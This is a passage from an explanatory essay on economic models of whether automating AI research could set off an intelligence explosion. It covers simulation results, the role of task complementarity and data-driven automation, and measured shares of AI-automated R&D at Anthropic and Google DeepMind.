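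To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges above. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 percent, only the condition on the human-only share failed in 7 percent, and both failed in the remaining 7 percent.

The first figure, 49 percent, is the share of draws that produce an explosion, with the draws taken from ranges chosen to span the published estimates. Wider or narrower ranges would give a different share, so the figure is not the probability of an explosion. The data are also noisy, describe past rather than current AI development, and do not all cover the same period. The efficiency estimate with the most weight runs from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures begin in late 2022.

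The simulations also leave out uncertainty about the model itself. The model does not include experiments' need for computing power, which could stop an explosion if Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right. It may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it represents AI with better judgment than any human about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency growth is the most important input to measure. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

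### How fast automation must advance across the economy

Davidson and colleagues do not account for bottlenecks from complementary tasks in their threshold of 13 percent automation. They argue that an explosion is still possible with these bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks in both algorithm and chip research fast enough.

The ceiling formula gives a rough estimate of how fast the human-only share must shrink. At the 13 percent threshold, each doubling of AI labor raised effective labor by 9.4 percent. For the human ceiling to rise as quickly, the human-only share must shrink by 4.4 percent per doubling if σ is 0.5, or by 6.1 percent if σ is 0.3.

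These small percentages add up quickly because AI labor is growing very fast. Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or about 2.2 doublings. At that rate, the human-only share in each sector would have to shrink by 9 percent a year with σ = 0.5, or 13 percent with σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate for private business was 1.7 percent a year.

Slower automation would not necessarily stop growth, because AI labor would also grow more slowly once its effects weakened. But it would rule out the explosion that the fixed threshold of 13 percent seemed to imply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would constrain progress.

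### Steady growth while people keep some tasks

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) show in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* that growth can stay steady, rather than explode, as the human share of tasks shrinks. In their model, machines take over more tasks and also get better at the tasks they already do. When tasks are complements, these two kinds of progress can balance each other.

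Suppose, for illustration, that machines improve by 4 percent a year, firms automate 1.4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and σ is 0.3. Capital's share of income then settles at one third. It also settles at a constant level in Jones and Tonetti's case of a vanishing human share.

Income per person then grows at 1.4/(1 − 0.3) = 2 percent a year, even if the population is constant and people never improve at their own tasks. After a century, people still do about a quarter of the tasks they did at the start. Automating twice as fast would double growth to 4 percent and raise capital's share to one half.

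These numbers are much closer to the last century of growth in rich countries than an explosion would be. But they depend on steady rates of automation and machine improvement. Jones and Liu model research as the source of both, in the tradition of Romer, so the rates again depend on the strength of spillovers. If research became harder faster than automation could compensate, both rates would fall, and so would growth.

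### When automation depends on data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model a different source of automation. In their model, AI gets better at a task by learning from data that the economy generates by doing the task. A self-driving car company, for example, collects driving data with every trip. The productivity of machines at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is between 0 and 1, so a 1% increase in data raises productivity by less than 1%.

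Once machines do most tasks, data accumulate according to

dD/dt ∝ D^η K

This has the same form as the research equation, with data in place of knowledge, machines in place of researchers, and η in place of φ. If the number of machines, K, is constant, data grow in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), and machine productivity in proportion to t^(η/(1−η)). The share of tasks that people do falls in inverse proportion to machine productivity:

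human share ∝ t^(−η/(1−η))

The human share of tasks approaches zero but shrinks by a smaller percentage each year. With η = 0.2, the value in the paper's examples, each halving comes 16 times as many years after the starting date as the one before. If the share had halved by year 10, it would halve again by year 160. With η = 0.5, it would halve again by year 20.

Steady growth therefore requires the human share of tasks to shrink at a constant percentage rate, as it does in Jones and Liu's model. Here the share shrinks, but not at a constant rate. With a fixed number of machines, output grows at the same declining rate as machine productivity.

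In this model, AI could also do the remaining human tasks, but people do them more cheaply because AI has too little data to be good at them. Farboodi and colleagues find that complementarity between tasks helps to automate them in the long run. Because production requires some of every task, the economy keeps performing those with little data, which generates more data for AI to learn from. If tasks were very good substitutes, production could concentrate on a few data-rich tasks, and the rest could remain unautomated.

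Data from one task can also help with another. Learning from emails may help a system write better advertisements, but it probably won't help it drive. If every task can eventually benefit from every other, even through a long chain of intermediate tasks, the economy approaches full automation no matter how substitutable the tasks are.

These spillovers lower the human share at each date but do not change the exponent of its long-run decline. If spillovers double the data available for each task, for example, the long-run effect is the same as if time passed twice as quickly. With η = 0.2, the human share is 16 percent lower at every date, yet each halving still takes 16 times as long as the last. In the short run, spillovers can make automation very uneven, with a well-connected core of tasks automating quickly while data reach the wider economy slowly.

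The outcome changes if the economy can save and build more machines. K then grows along with output, and Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth becomes explosive in finite time for any η above zero, while wages stagnate. This resembles Growiec's result that any positive spillover is enough once machines can accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues' result depends on the strong assumption that more data can make machines productive without limit at every task.

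### How much of AI research is automated now

AI research is the best place to look for a shrinking human share, because companies there use AI heavily and have begun to measure the results. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each one. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has published only aggregate shares, so outsiders cannot see which tasks people still do.

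*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The remaining share fell from 99 to 74 percent, a pace that would halve it in a year.

If better algorithms account for 46 percent of that decline, as in the baseline calibration, they shrink the human part by about 27 percent a year. That is just under the 28 percent that the condition requires, and far less than the 69 percent estimated from time horizons. The comparison is crude, because five months at one company do not establish a trend and much of the remaining work already combines people and AI. Still, it suggests that the human-only share may be closer to being the obstacle than a return of 3.45 implies.

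In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and organizational investment.

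Complementary tasks can explain how AI could write most of the code without speeding up progress much. If people are essential to 88 percent of research work, even unlimited AI labor raises research effort by only 20 to 40 percent. At 74 percent, the limit is higher:

| | Work AI does with little or no human involvement | Most that research effort could rise, σ = 0.3 | Most that it could rise, σ = 0.61 | Reported speed-up of progress |
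|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | 12% of code changes | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | None significant |
| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 26% of research and development | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | About twofold |

The limits in the table come from the ceiling formula and assume that people do all other work without AI. To the extent that AI helps with that work, the limits are too low.

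The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up comes from an assessment METR carried out inside the company from August to October 2026. As Globaia summarizes it, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessors would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Most of it came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

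Google DeepMind's position may also have changed since October. The News International reported on an interview, published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim may reflect newer models or a broader definition of help. An interview is weaker evidence than the earlier measurements, but it is more recent, and five months were enough for the situation at Anthropic to change.

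Time horizons also suggest that automation is speeding up. They doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by models that reason before they answer.

But the tasks used to measure time horizons are tidier than most research. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they need little outside context. The average task has about three of the 16 features that METR lists as making real work messy, and none has more than eight. An AI system can therefore improve at long tasks without improving as much at vague ones.

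People often suggest that choosing what to work on will remain a human task. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of AI and human researchers' decisions about the next steps in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Such failures show that AI research still needs people, but not whether or when AI will take over the remaining work.
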